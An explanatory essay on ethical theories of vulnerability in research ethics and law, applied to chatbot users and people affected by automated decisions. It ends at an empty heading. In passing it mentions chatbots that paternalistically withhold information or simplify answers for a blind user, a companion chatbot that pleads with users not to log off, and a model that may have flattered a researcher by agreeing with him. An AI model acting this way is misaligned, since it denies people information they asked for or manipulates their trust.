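# Conceptions of vulnerability in ethics and their application to AI users and affected parties

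## What it means to call someone vulnerable

In ethics, being vulnerable means being exposed to a possible harm or wrong, with limited power to prevent it. The word comes from the Latin *vulnus*, a wound, and doctors, courts and aid agencies use it to identify people who need more care than usual. Philosophers disagree about who those people are. Some think everyone is vulnerable, while others list groups at risk. Some classify vulnerabilities by whether they come from being human, from circumstances or from injustice. Others describe layers of vulnerability that a person can gain and lose, and still others look for dependence on another's choices. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this disagreement more practical, because a chatbot may talk with a child or a widow without detecting it, and an automated system may set the income of someone who has never heard of it.

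Much of the careful work on vulnerability comes from research ethics, the field concerned with experiments on people, where a definition helps decide who may take part. A definition can do harm by counting too many people as vulnerable or too few. *A Combined Approach to Vulnerability in Research Ethics* (Vaters, 2021) gives the example of pregnant women, whom researchers have historically counted as vulnerable and so excluded from most clinical trials. As a result, doctors lack tested medicines that they can safely recommend in pregnancy, which leaves the women less protected. Researchers can also overlook someone who is vulnerable, such as an older patient with a degenerative brain disorder who might be able to give valid consent one week but not two weeks later. If they check only whether she consented on the day, they will enrol her without noticing that she may soon be unable to consent.

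### The form of the claim

The statement "children are vulnerable" leaves out most of what a listener would need in order to act on it. *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics* (Formosa) gives the full form: some x is susceptible to some y inflicted by some z. The x is the person (or vase, or species), y is the harm, and z is its source. The y has to be bad for x, so a person can't be vulnerable to a pay rise, and x has to be something that can be damaged, which rules out an ordinary rock. Vulnerability also comes in degrees. For example, men are vulnerable to breast cancer, but much less so than women.

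People who call children vulnerable usually don't specify who or what threatens them, or what harm they might suffer, because there are so many possibilities. This omission is harmless in conversation but can do harm in a policy. Suppose a company wants to protect children who use its chatbot and is deciding whether to let parents read the conversations. Parental access would help a child whom a stranger is trying to exploit, but it would endanger a child who is asking for help with an abusive parent. Unless the threat and the harm are specified, the claim that children are vulnerable supports both allowing and refusing parental access.

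Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), a book about where special responsibilities come from, puts a further condition on z. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a philosophy teaching blog, quotes the main passages. A person is always vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats, and some agent must be able to choose whether "to cause or to avert threatened harm". Formosa finds this too narrow, since people are vulnerable to tsunamis as well as to each other, and to attack as well as to neglect. This reading of Goodin seems slightly unfair, because the quoted passages allow for natural threats, and for harms that people do as well as harms they fail to stop. They require only that somebody could make a difference, which in a tsunami might be the agency that runs the warning sirens. The two philosophers seem to disagree only about harms that no agent could affect.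 Goodin's condition is the more useful one for working out who owes what to whom, because the thing that does the harm may not be the party able to stop it. For example, when a chatbot produces a cruel sentence, the company that trained it could have made such sentences rarer.

Vulnerability is also a disposition, a property that shows itself only under certain conditions. A glass in a padded box is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a person can be vulnerable to fraud for forty years without meeting a fraudster. So someone who was never harmed may still have been vulnerable, and being vulnerable is different from having been harmed. Goodin illustrates the second point by remarking that it would be odd to call a condemned man "(merely) vulnerable to the hangman", because the execution is settled and the word suggests that it might still be avoided. Formosa replies that only the "merely"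 is wrong, because the man is vulnerable to the hangman and the harm is also inevitable. Formosa is probably right as a matter of logic, since a falling glass is still fragile. But Goodin is right about how the word is normally used, which helps explain why "vulnerable" is a weak thing to say of someone who has already been harmed.

Philosophers who treat vulnerability as a disposition disagree about whether it belongs to the person or to the person's surroundings. Martin, Tavaglione and Hurst (2014), in *Resolving the conflict*, start from the person. They hold that all living beings with certain kinds of interests are vulnerable, but that they differ in how likely their vulnerability is to show itself. Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, objects with an example from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick. A defence system outside a city's limits makes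 the city safe from attack. If the system is switched off, the city becomes vulnerable, although nothing inside it has changed. The same is true of someone who walks with bodyguards one day and alone the next.

The example seems to show that exposure to a given attack depends on surroundings. It less clearly counts against the general claim about beings with interests, because Martin and colleagues could answer that the city was always the kind of thing an attack would damage. Either way, a person can become less vulnerable without anything about them changing.

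### Harm or wrong

Vulnerability is most often understood as vulnerability to harm. Schroeder and Gefenas (2009), in *Vulnerability*, start from the dictionary definition, which is being exposed to the possibility of attack or harm, physical or emotional. Everyone is vulnerable in this sense, but to very different degrees. In the figures they cite, homicide killed 0.8 of every 100,000 Germans aged 10 to 29 and 15.3 of every 100,000 Mexicans. They argue that exposure alone is not enough to make someone vulnerable. A woman hunted by an assassin is in danger but not vulnerable if she knows about the threat and rides in a bullet-proof car. Lacking protection is not enough either, since a resident of Cologne who owns no mosquito net is not vulnerable to malaria. Their final definition requires both a significant probability of an identifiable harm and a substantial lack of the ability or means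 to protect oneself.

Schroeder and Gefenas use two medical studies as a test case. In one, healthy British volunteers join an early trial of an HIV vaccine. In the other, Kenyan sex workers let geneticists use blood samples that a clinic has already taken. Schroeder and Gefenas check each group for four dangers: a poor balance of risk and benefit, a breach of privacy, invalid consent, and no access to whatever the research produces. Each group faces two of them. If the groups swapped studies, the sex workers would face three and the volunteers one. The people are the same in both versions, so we would miss this difference if we judged vulnerability by who they are alone.

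In *Vulnerability in research and health care; describing the elephant in the room?*, Hurst (2008) defines vulnerability in terms of wrong rather than harm, as "an identifiably increased likelihood of incurring additional or greater wrong". A wrong is a failure to give someone what that person has a valid claim to, and wrongs and harms can occur separately. A climber hit by a falling rock is harmed, but nobody has wronged him. A nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity and tells no one has wronged the neighbour without making her life any worse. Martin and colleagues similarly describe particularly vulnerable patients as those whose interests others are more likely to consider unjustly.

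This view helpfully explains why a person's vulnerability obliges others to act. For Hurst, the obligation comes from claims the person already had. A patient who does not speak the doctors' language has the same claim to an explanation as everyone else on the ward but is less likely to get one, so the hospital should find her an interpreter. However, the view requires someone to specify what people's claims are. *Fleshing Out Vulnerability* lists seven for health care, including physical integrity, autonomy, the social bases of self-respect and communal belonging. People who disagree about politics may not accept all seven.

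The word "increased" creates a second difficulty. If a company deceives all its customers equally, no customer runs a higher risk than the rest, so none counts as vulnerable. Hurst answers that the definition covers only *special* protection and does not affect the protection everyone can claim. That seems right, but it means that having no vulnerable customers does not count in the company's favour.

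The two definitions are closer than they look, because Schroeder and Gefenas count violations of rights to well-being, autonomy and justice as harms. By that standard, the nurse has probably harmed her neighbour. The definitions still differ when a person faces a natural danger that is nobody's fault. Schroeder and Gefenas's definition can count that person as vulnerable, but Hurst's can do so only if someone who owes the person help is unusually likely to withhold it.

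### Users, affected parties and what they might be owed

A user is a person who interacts with an AI system directly, such as a student who asks a chatbot to explain an equation. An affected party is anyone whose interests the system's outputs or decisions affect, whether or not they use it, such as a job applicant whose CV a program ranks last. Every user is an affected party, but affected parties who are not users may be less able to protect themselves. The student can rephrase the question or close the window, while the applicant may not know that a program ranked the CV.

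Calling someone vulnerable does not settle how to respond. One possible response is extra protection, meaning added safeguards or care in how an AI system treats that person. For example, a banking assistant might ask a user who seems confused to confirm a large transfer.

Giving a person extra weight means counting their gains and losses for more than other people's when adding up interests. For example, a program that plans hospital transport might evaluate a new route that would save ten passengers three minutes each but lengthen one dialysis patient's trip by twenty. If everyone's minutes count equally, the total gain of 30 minutes exceeds the loss of 20, and the program adopts the route. If the patient's minutes count double, the loss becomes 40, and the program rejects it.

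Giving someone extra voice means giving their judgments or votes more influence over how a system behaves. For example, a company could poll its customers on how an assistant should describe photographs and count each blind customer's vote twice.

The claims that someone needs protection, should have a vote, or has weightier interests are easy to confuse, and an argument for one may not support the others. A toddler needs a great deal of protection but cannot use a vote, while a blind customer might want a vote and find the protection insulting. A high risk of mistreatment also does not show that a person's interests are weightier or more urgent than a neighbour's. It may show only that others should take more care not to overlook them.

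### Paternalism

The duty to protect vulnerable people can also conflict with the duty to respect their autonomy. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, name reconciling the two as one of the field's open problems. Protection is paternalistic when it overrides or steers a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the one who interferes does so only because they believe it will benefit the person. Force, threats, lying and withholding information that the person has a right to have are all clear cases. A chatbot can easily withhold information in this way. If it gives a frightened patient a vaguer account of her prognosis than she asked for, it may well meet all three conditions,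 even though nobody has forbidden her anything.

Soft paternalists interfere only with choices that are uninformed or unfree, while hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to interfere with informed, free choices too. The usual illustration comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and the bystander who knows about the damage does not speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he does and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist might stop him even then.

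Mill's example of the man crossing a damaged bridge makes the line between acceptable and unacceptable interference look sharper than it is. The man either knows about the damage or he doesn't, but the freedom of a choice is often a matter of degree, because grief, habit and pressure from others can each be stronger or weaker. Age complicates the line further, because Mill thought the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind, but on whoever objects to interfering with a child.

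### Four people

An account of vulnerability should address each of the following people, but it is not obvious in advance how.

A 15-year-old boy talks every day to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend. He is content, and nobody around him has noticed anything wrong. If he is vulnerable, it is hard to say to what, and the z term is hard to specify too. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) describes "displaced vulnerability", in which the user opens up within a conversation while the provider, which controls how the chatbot responds, stands outside that conversation and does not answer to the user within it. The boy confides in a companion that the company can change overnight.

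A surgeon whose husband died three weeks ago asks a general-purpose chatbot for comfort at two in the morning. She is well informed, well paid and used to making hard decisions, and she has friends she could call. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) includes bereavement among the circumstances that produce or intensify vulnerability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, found that even users with robust support sometimes turn to AI in a crisis, and that robust support appeared in the conversations more often than collapsed support. If she tells the chatbot that she wants to keep talking until dawn, it is hard to know whether a soft paternalist would have to respect that choice.

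A blind lawyer uses an AI assistant to read scanned contracts aloud and draft replies. He knows his field and exactly what he wants from the tool. If the assistant misreads a clause, he may have no quick way to check the page, and his client could lose the case because of the mistake. The assistant could also disadvantage him by responding to his blindness with simplified answers or warnings that his sighted colleagues never see.

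The fourth person claims a state benefit, and an AI system sets the amount. She has never used the system and does not know what information it holds about her. If the amount is too low, she may fall behind with the rent. An official at the benefits agency could correct the amount if she finds out it is wrong and can get the official to look.

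## Universal vulnerability and lists of vulnerable groups

One way to protect vulnerable people is to begin by listing who they are. Research ethics began this way in the 1970s, and official rules still tend to. The alternative is to begin from the idea that everyone is vulnerable and ask what everyone needs. The American legal scholar Martha Fineman thinks the law should work this way.

### How research ethics built its lists

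The lists go back to the *Belmont Report* (1979), in which a US national commission set out principles for research on people. The commission was responding to past abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers watched the disease progress in poor, rural black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available.

The commission named "racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick, and the institutionalized" as examples of groups that needed protection. It reasoned that because these people are easy to find where research happens, depend on others, and often can't consent freely, researchers may keep choosing them out of convenience. The commission therefore explained what threatened the groups it listed, which later guidelines have not always done.

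Under these principles, the ethics committee that must approve a study before it starts should require researchers to justify involving a vulnerable population, given the risks, the expected benefits and the condition of the people concerned. If the study is risky and offers no treatment, researchers should first turn to people who already carry fewer burdens, unless the study is about a condition specific to the vulnerable group. The committee should also review what researchers offer participants, because a payment that most people could easily refuse may unduly influence someone who is especially vulnerable.

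Protection can go as far as excluding people from a study altogether. The commission recognized that this has a drawback and gave prisoners as an example. Respect for prisoners seems to require letting them volunteer like anyone else, but prison conditions may pressure them into joining studies they would otherwise refuse. The commission called this a dilemma and did not resolve it.

Many laws and guidelines list vulnerable groups, but far fewer define vulnerability. Findley and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, found that at least 146 countries set out categories of vulnerable people in their laws and regulations. AI rules such as the EU AI Act also name vulnerable groups. Bracken-Roche, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics*, studied eleven national and international guidelines and found that only three defined vulnerability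 or vulnerable subjects. Rogers (2021), in the handbook chapter *Vulnerability*, reports that the eleven guidelines together mentioned 32 characteristics that mark a person as vulnerable.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) tried to move away from lists in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016). To avoid treating everyone in a class as vulnerable, it described characteristics that can make people vulnerable, such as a limited capacity to consent, a low place in a hierarchy (like that of a medical student whose professor is running the study), or living in a prison, nursing home or other institution. But it then named the groups that people have traditionally considered vulnerable, including welfare recipients, the unemployed, refugees, nomads and people with disabilities.

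This list resembles the old one but comes with different instructions. A committee has to consider how far the people in these groups have the characteristics that CIOMS describes, and add protections only where they are needed. For example, it might allow no more than minimal risk in procedures that can't benefit the participants, or require a relative's permission as well as the participant's own. It must not exclude people because of stereotypes. It also needs empirical evidence before concluding that a whole group requires special protection, and pregnancy alone no longer counts as a reason to do so.

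The World Medical Association (WMA) made a similar change to the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of principles for medical research. The 2013 version allowed research with a vulnerable group only if it met the group's health needs, the group stood to benefit, and the work could not be done in a "non-vulnerable" group. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, people consulted on the revision complained that excluding vulnerable people by default had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge", especially about women, children and marginalised racial and ethnic groups. Researchers must now weigh the harms of leaving people out against the harms of including them, as shown in the WMA's side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts, *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024).

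Suppose a company wants to test a migraine drug on both adults and children. Under the 2013 wording, a committee could exclude the children because adults are available. Under the 2024 wording, the committee also has to ask whether excluding them would leave doctors guessing at a child's dose. If it would, the children can take part, with extra support and protection.

The WMA also replaced "non-vulnerable" with "less vulnerable", because people at a meeting in Washington had pointed out that almost no participant has zero vulnerability. With this small edit, the WMA conceded a good deal to the universal view. The edit also makes the committee's task harder, because it must now compare two groups that are both vulnerable to some degree.

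### Wrongly included and wrongly left out

In 2004 the ethicist Carol Levine and her colleagues argued that lists of vulnerable groups include people who don't belong on them and leave out people who do. Levine explained in an interview for *Group questions value of vulnerability designation* (2005) that two neighbours may belong to the same "vulnerable" population although one understands the risks of a study far better than the other. Rogers makes the same point about teenagers under sixteen, only some of whom can understand complex information well enough to consent.

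People can also be at risk without belonging to any recognised group. Levine's example is people with a rare genetic disease, who may be especially open to pressure when researchers offer an experimental therapy. Rogers gives the starker example of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer who was fully able to consent and died in an asthma study. Rogers traces such deaths to failures around the participant, which in Roche's case included poor manufacturing standards for the drug she inhaled. A committee would not have discovered that danger by asking only whether she belonged to a vulnerable group.

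Levine's other objection is that labels lead committees to focus on the wrong things. Committees tend to ask whether people can give informed consent and, if they can, don't ask what special risks the study itself poses. Labels can also hide problems outside the study. Poor people may join trials because they have no other way to see a doctor. Levine accepts that this is a concern, but thinks the problem is that they can't afford health care, and calling them bad candidates for research doesn't solve it.

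Levine and her colleagues therefore want committees to sort studies as well as people. A study would get special scrutiny if it met any one of three conditions:

- it tries out a scientific advance in humans for the first time, especially if the intervention is new or irreversible;
- it carries a known or credible risk of significant harm, with no direct medical benefit to offset it;
- it raises ethical questions on which there is no consensus.

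This would protect everyone in a dangerous study, including people who are on no list. It might have helped Roche, because a healthy volunteer gets no medical benefit from an asthma study, but only if the committee had recognised that the risk was significant. An AI company could similarly review risky features, such as a companion chatbot's pleas to users not to log off, before asking who uses them. However, the company would still not know how to treat two users of the same feature who need different things. Levine still supports the existing special protections for children and wants clearer ones for people with diminished mental capacity.

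Schroeder and Gefenas respond to a related complaint, that the idea of vulnerability has become "too vague and too broad". In the 2000 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, vulnerable people included those who could not consent, those who would not benefit personally from the research, and those whose research was combined with medical care. These groups included both healthy volunteers and patients, so almost no one was left out. Schroeder and Gefenas quote Forster, Emanuel and Grady, who objected that "if everyone is vulnerable, no one is entitled to special protection."

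The critics' inference holds only if vulnerability is all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, everyone can be vulnerable and some people can still be entitled to more protection than others. Each person could also need special protection from a different threat. But the critics are right about how a committee would use the 2000 list, because it includes neither degrees of vulnerability nor particular threats.

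Broad categories also group together people in very different positions. Schroeder and Gefenas compare the unemployed in Sweden, who are supported by a comprehensive welfare state, with the unemployed in Zimbabwe, who might join an exploitative study for a meal or a health check. They also cite the bioethicist David Resnik, who objects to a category that would give a white businessman in a South African city the same protections as a black village woman in Ethiopia.

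Schroeder and Gefenas's solution is to apply their two-part test of significant risk and substantial lack of protection. This narrows the idea of vulnerability but does less to clarify it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "significant" and "substantial", and Schroeder and Gefenas admit that it is difficult to say when ordinary human fragility becomes serious enough to call for special protection.

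### Fineman's vulnerable subject

Fineman would not begin by asking who is vulnerable, because she thinks the answer is everyone. Fineman, in *Understanding the Duty to Care*, sets out her theory in four steps:

1. The law should start from facts about human bodies. It now starts from ideals such as independence and liberty, which she thinks give an unrealistic picture of people.
2. Everyone has a body that illness, accidents and changes in their surroundings can affect. So everyone depends, all their lives, on institutions such as families, schools, workplaces and health systems. These provide "resilience", meaning the resources that help a person cope.
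3. These institutions are not natural. People made them through law and politics, and a democratic state is better placed to set their rules than markets, religions or companies are.
4. Institutions put people into unequal pairs, such as parent and child, employer and employee, or doctor and patient. The inequality is unavoidable, so the law should ask how to divide power and responsibility fairly within each pair.

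Fineman concludes that the law should replace the independent adult of liberal theory, who mainly needs the state not to interfere, with the "vulnerable subject". This person needs the state to make sure that hospitals, schools and workplaces function well, and doesn't have to prove membership of a protected class first. Fineman therefore writes more about the state's responsibility to provide good institutions than about an individual's right to care.

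The first two steps are hard to dispute, at least as claims about what people are like, but the third is weaker. People's dependence on institutions doesn't show who should run them, and some people would trust a church or a market more than a ministry. Fineman's best support for this step is that these institutions already rely on the law to recognise them and often to regulate them, so the state can't really stay out. This seems right, but it shows only that the state is responsible for how institutions work, not that it will handle that responsibility well.

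Research ethics already relies on universal vulnerability more than its lists of vulnerable groups suggest. As Rogers points out, researchers must get informed consent from everyone, because any participant might mistake an experiment for accepted treatment. They must provide pain relief because anyone can suffer pain. Universal rules like these are attractive for AI systems, which often know very little about the person they are dealing with. If a chatbot tells every user that it can't keep secrets from the company that runs it, a frightened 13-year-old gets the warning even if no one knows her age.

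The main objection to Fineman is that universal vulnerability gives no basis for ranking claims. Every patient in a hospital is ill, which explains why the hospital exists but not whom the doctors should see first. Similarly, suppose an official has time to reopen only one of two disputed benefit decisions. Both claimants have bodies and depend on the agency, so universal vulnerability gives the official no reason to choose one over the other.

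A defender of Fineman can reply that resilience is unequally distributed. If one claimant has savings and a sister with a spare room, while the other faces eviction on Monday, the official should take the second case first. This is a good answer, but it ranks the claimants by resilience, and universal vulnerability explains only why both are owed something.

The reply may also reintroduce groups. An official can read two files, but an agency with 200,000 needs a quicker method and will probably sort claimants by age, disability or rent arrears. On a traditional list, membership of a group is itself the reason for protection, but on Fineman's view it could only be evidence that someone has little resilience, and the agency should set it aside if the person's file shows otherwise. Starting from the traditional groups, CIOMS reached much the same position when it told committees to check whether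 people in them actually have the characteristics that make someone vulnerable.

The bigger remaining difference is in the remedies. An ethics committee protects a person from a particular study, whereas Fineman would change the institutions that left the person with so little protection. Fineman's remedy would help more people, but it is slow, and neither a committee nor an AI company can carry it out alone.

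### Experts who trust chatbots

Lists of vulnerable groups are usually based on disadvantage, so they are likely to miss people whose education and status contribute to their vulnerability. Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, argues that this is happening with chatbots. The main example is the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, a famous sceptic, who published an essay in May 2026 concluding, after three days of conversation, that a chatbot he had named Claudia was conscious. Dawkins has a high income, an excellent education and good access to technology, so the usual markers of disadvantage would not have identified him as vulnerable.

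Ximenes explains the case with two ideas. "Co-construction blindness" is a user's failure to notice that their own questions, tone and history have partly shaped a chatbot's answers, which they therefore treat as independent opinions. Ximenes thinks almost everyone has this blindness by default, and that expertise in biology or business does not remove it, because the protection comes from knowing how language models produce text. "Asymmetric epistemic vulnerability" is the claim that the same mistake has much larger consequences when the user has authority. A famous scientist who wrongly concludes that a chatbot is conscious can spread the mistake to a large audience, whereas few people will hear about it from an unknown user.

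The evidence for these claims is thin, consisting mainly of one public case and one conversation between Ximenes and a language model. When Ximenes told the model that it had been defending Dawkins, it agreed and suggested that it had deferred to him because he is a respected figure in its training data. But the model may only have been agreeing with Ximenes, which is the kind of effect Ximenes warns about. The Dawkins case also counts as an error only if the chatbot was not conscious, which Ximenes assumes. Ximenes acknowledges that the main claims still need testing, including that expertise offers no protection and that experts' errors spread further.

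Even if the claims are true, "asymmetric vulnerability" is a slightly misleading name. Ximenes says explicitly that high-status users don't suffer more. They are exposed to the same mistake as everyone else, and the additional harm falls on the people who believe them. In Dawkins's case, this would make his readers vulnerable to him.

The paper still makes a reasonable case against relying on disadvantage alone, since it is at least plausible that a professor can misjudge a chatbot as badly as a student can. It also follows the same pattern as Fineman's theory. Ximenes starts from a weakness that everyone shares and recommends telling all users about it, but then has to say who needs the warning most urgently, and so produces a new list of groups: domain experts, senior executives and public intellectuals.

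### What each view says of the four people

The 15-year-old with the companion chatbot is on nearly every list of vulnerable groups. In medical research, CIOMS would require a parent's permission as well as his own agreement, and a company could copy that rule for its chatbot. Being on the list would get him some protection, but it wouldn't show that the danger comes from a company that can change his companion overnight. Fineman's fourth step is more useful. She doesn't mention chatbot users and providers, but they are another unequal pair, and legislators and courts could ask what a company owes to someone who has come to rely on a product that it alone controls.

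No standard list would include the surgeon, because bereavement is not a traditional category and she otherwise seems able to look after herself. Fineman's view includes her, since anyone can experience grief. But a ranking of claims would put her near the bottom because of her income and friends. That may be a mistake at two in the morning, when her friends are asleep. If Ximenes is right, the surgeon's medical training won't help her judge the chatbot's answers either.

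The way someone uses a list affects how they would treat the blind lawyer. People with disabilities are among the traditional groups that CIOMS names, so a careless reader would mark him as vulnerable and start simplifying his documents. Someone who first checked the characteristics would find that he can consent, has no superior pressing him and doesn't live in an institution. They would rightly leave his documents alone, but might miss the real problem, that he has no quick way to check what the assistant reads to him. Fineman would look for the institution that could provide one. For instance, a court could require contracts in a format that he can search with a second program.

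The woman whose benefit an AI system sets is also on the traditional list, as a welfare recipient. But the lists in research ethics were written for people whom researchers recruit, and the field's main safeguards are asking for consent and allowing refusal. Nobody recruited her, and she can't refuse the system's decision as a patient can refuse to join a trial. Fineman's theory fits her case best of the four, because the state set up the agency she depends on and is responsible for how it works, whether or not she ever complains. The theory would support regular checks on the amounts the system sets for everyone. If hers is wrong, though, the theory can't justify giving her case priority until somebody finds out how close she is to losing her home.

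## Inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability

Fineman's theory explains why we owe something to everyone, while a list of vulnerable groups is meant to identify the people who need more. The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds want an account that does both, so they classify vulnerabilities instead of people. They published a first version in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (2012). In a fuller version, published in *Vulnerability* (2014), an essay collection they edited, they distinguish three sources of vulnerability and two states it can be in.

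### Three sources and two states

Inherent vulnerability, the kind Fineman stresses, comes from being human. It includes exposure to loneliness and humiliation as well as illness. Some of it is constant, since anyone gets hungry after a few hours without food, and some varies with age, health and disability.

Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, and it can be brief or last for years. Suppose a flood destroys two families' homes. One family lives in a rich country, has insurance and gets help from the government, so it may recover after several weeks in emergency housing. The other lives in a poor country and has neither insurance nor help, so it may never recover.

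Pathogenic vulnerability is a kind of situational vulnerability that the three philosophers find especially troubling. It can come from injustice or abuse, or from an attempt to help that backfires. Rogers gives an example of the latter in *Vulnerability Part 1*, an interview on the Just Emergencies podcast. A policy pays for a carer to visit an elderly woman so that she can stay in her own home. But she is now alone with the carer, who could abuse her more easily than if she lived with her family or in an institution where more people were watching. Rogers admits that doctors use "pathogenic" differently, but the three kept the term after people liked it at a conference.

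A vulnerability from any of these sources can be dispositional (latent) or occurrent (active now). This sense of "dispositional" is narrower than the one in which all vulnerability is a disposition. For example, all women who can become pregnant are dispositionally vulnerable to life-threatening complications in childbirth. Whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on such things as her health, her medical history and whether she can get to a hospital.

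Mackenzie applies the whole scheme to Ali, an imaginary asylum seeker in a detention centre. His underlying health is an inherent source of vulnerability, but most sources are situational, including separation from his family and anxiety about the future. Some of these are also pathogenic, because he fled persecution and the country where he sought safety then detained him. If these pressures have not yet made him mentally ill, his vulnerability to mental illness is dispositional.

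Mackenzie adds that if Ali is already ill, his vulnerability is occurrent. This doesn't quite fit her own definition of an occurrent vulnerability as one that puts someone at imminent risk of harm. The definition is more useful than the example because a helper who applies it would act before Ali becomes ill.

The three sources overlap. Losing a job creates situational vulnerability, but long unemployment can damage someone's health and so increase their inherent vulnerability. Rogers readily calls the taxonomy "messy", partly in response to the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who thought its categories were too rigid.

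### Who owes what

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, like Hurst, find it more plausible that duties come from claims people already have, such as a claim to have their basic needs met, than from vulnerability itself. Knowing the source of the vulnerability then helps to identify what kind of response would meet the claim.

Nobody can eliminate inherent vulnerability entirely, although a vaccine can permanently remove part of it. Mackenzie expects a just society to reduce its effects and to keep the burden from falling mainly on disadvantaged people. She therefore assigns most of the responsibility to the state, through measures such as universal health care, public housing and disability insurance.

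Situational vulnerability calls for helping people who are in trouble now and reducing the risk that others will get into the same trouble. The help may have to continue indefinitely. For instance, income support can keep a single mother out of hardship while it is paid, but she remains dispositionally vulnerable if a government could withdraw it.

When vulnerability is pathogenic, whoever is causing it should stop. In a disaster, Rogers would also give priority to people whom pathogenic vulnerability has unfairly made worse off. She suggests that aid workers use the concept as a checklist to avoid adding to the damage. For example, an aid team that arrives without enough supplies and uses up the local water makes things worse for the people it came to help.

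The taxonomy is less useful for deciding which person or organisation has to act. When a flood that was nobody's fault harms many people, classifying their vulnerability as situational doesn't settle how much a neighbour, an insurer or a government should each do. Rogers and colleagues do hold that how someone became vulnerable matters. For example, a landlord who wrongly evicts a tenant plausibly owes her more than a stranger with a spare room does.

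### Why help should restore autonomy

Whatever the source of vulnerability, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds want every response to enable or restore the person's autonomy as far as possible. Their main reason is that vulnerability often makes people feel powerless. If helpers take over all the decisions, they may remove the danger but make the powerlessness worse. A duty only to protect also makes paternalism too easy to justify.

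This demand makes sense on the three philosophers' relational theory of autonomy, which holds that people can develop and use the capacity to run their own lives only with a lot of support from others. An interpreter, for example, makes a patient more autonomous by helping her understand her options. The philosophers accept that help can't always restore a sense of control, as when an illness is incapacitating.

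Their main example of a response that went wrong is the Australian government's 2007 intervention in the Northern Territory. An official inquiry into the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities had stressed the history behind the problem and the importance of local control. The government instead declared an emergency. It increased policing, restricted alcohol, limited where Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments, and suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act.

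Some communities welcomed some of these measures, but the board that later reviewed the intervention reported "intense hurt and anger at being isolated on the basis of race" and found that the resulting resistance had made the measures less effective. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the intervention made Aboriginal people more vulnerable to legal penalties and official intrusion, often with little evidence that this protected children.

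They prefer a plan for national disability insurance that an Australian government commission published in 2011. The plan based support on how a disability affected someone's life, regardless of its cause, and aimed to give disabled people more choice. Even this plan had a pathogenic element, because it assumed that relatives would go on providing most of the care unpaid. That would leave carers poorer and put disabled people at risk if their relatives were unable or unwilling to help.

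The Northern Territory case is persuasive partly because the intervention seems to have failed both to respect communities' wishes and to protect their children. A policy that overrode a community's wishes but clearly protected its children would be harder to judge. The phrase "as far as possible" allows for such a policy but doesn't specify how much autonomy may be given up for a given amount of safety.

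### One concept or two?

Armstrong asks how one concept can cover both universal and situational vulnerability, since human beings can always be hurt, whereas a family's vulnerability after a flood is temporary.

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds treat inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability as distinct but overlapping kinds, and add that people ultimately experience all vulnerability in their bodies, even when its source is a flood or a bad law. Armstrong thinks this taxonomy sorts the cases without showing what unites them, because the mere possibility of a harm is different from an increased likelihood of it. That difference may not be as deep as Armstrong suggests, since a single concept of height lets us say both that everyone has a height and that only some people are tall. But we know what height is, whereas the taxonomy doesn't identify a single thing that everyone has and some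 people have more of.

Martin and colleagues define vulnerability as a disposition to have one's interests frustrated. They think this disposition is intrinsic, meaning that a person has it whatever their circumstances, and that only the likelihood of it showing itself varies. On this view, a flood makes a family more likely to be harmed, but it doesn't make them vulnerable.

Armstrong argues that the disposition is extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on surroundings, as with the city whose defence system is switched off. The argument relies on the idea that an exact duplicate of a thing must share its intrinsic dispositions. Bill Clinton is recognisable, but an exact duplicate of him in a world where nobody had heard of him would not be. Armstrong thinks vulnerability works in the same way. Hospital patients, for example, have an interest in hearing their own language. They aren't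 vulnerable to being addressed in another language where everyone speaks theirs, but they may become vulnerable if the community around them changes, even though they are the same as before.

As with the city, Martin and colleagues could reply that these patients were vulnerable all along, with a likelihood of harm close to zero. Armstrong doubts that such a low likelihood counts as vulnerability. The disagreement here seems to be partly about how to use the word "vulnerable".

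On Armstrong's account, everyone can still be vulnerable because everyone is always in some circumstances that expose them to harm. The account is less convincing for dangers that come from inside the body. Armstrong admits that vulnerability to a brain aneurysm seems to depend wholly on the person, but sets such cases aside as morally uninteresting because nobody can predict or prevent them. This is not a very good reason, since doctors can find and treat some aneurysms before they burst, and a person's vulnerability to one was surely the same kind of property before doctors learned how.

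How we think of vulnerability can affect whether we try to change the person or the surroundings. If we think of it as something inside a patient who speaks a minority language, we may offer her lessons in the majority language, whereas we are more likely to hire an interpreter if we think of it as a relation between her and the hospital. Neither theory strictly requires either remedy. Martin and colleagues can still support hiring an interpreter as a protection against unjust treatment, and Armstrong can still support vaccination, which changes the person.

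Armstrong's account makes it harder to blame people for what others do to them. Black Americans are vulnerable to police violence because of how the police treat them, not because their bodies are easier to injure than anyone else's, so the police's treatment of them needs to change. This seems a good reason to look at people's surroundings first, at least where the danger comes from other people or institutions.

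### A companion chatbot that backfires

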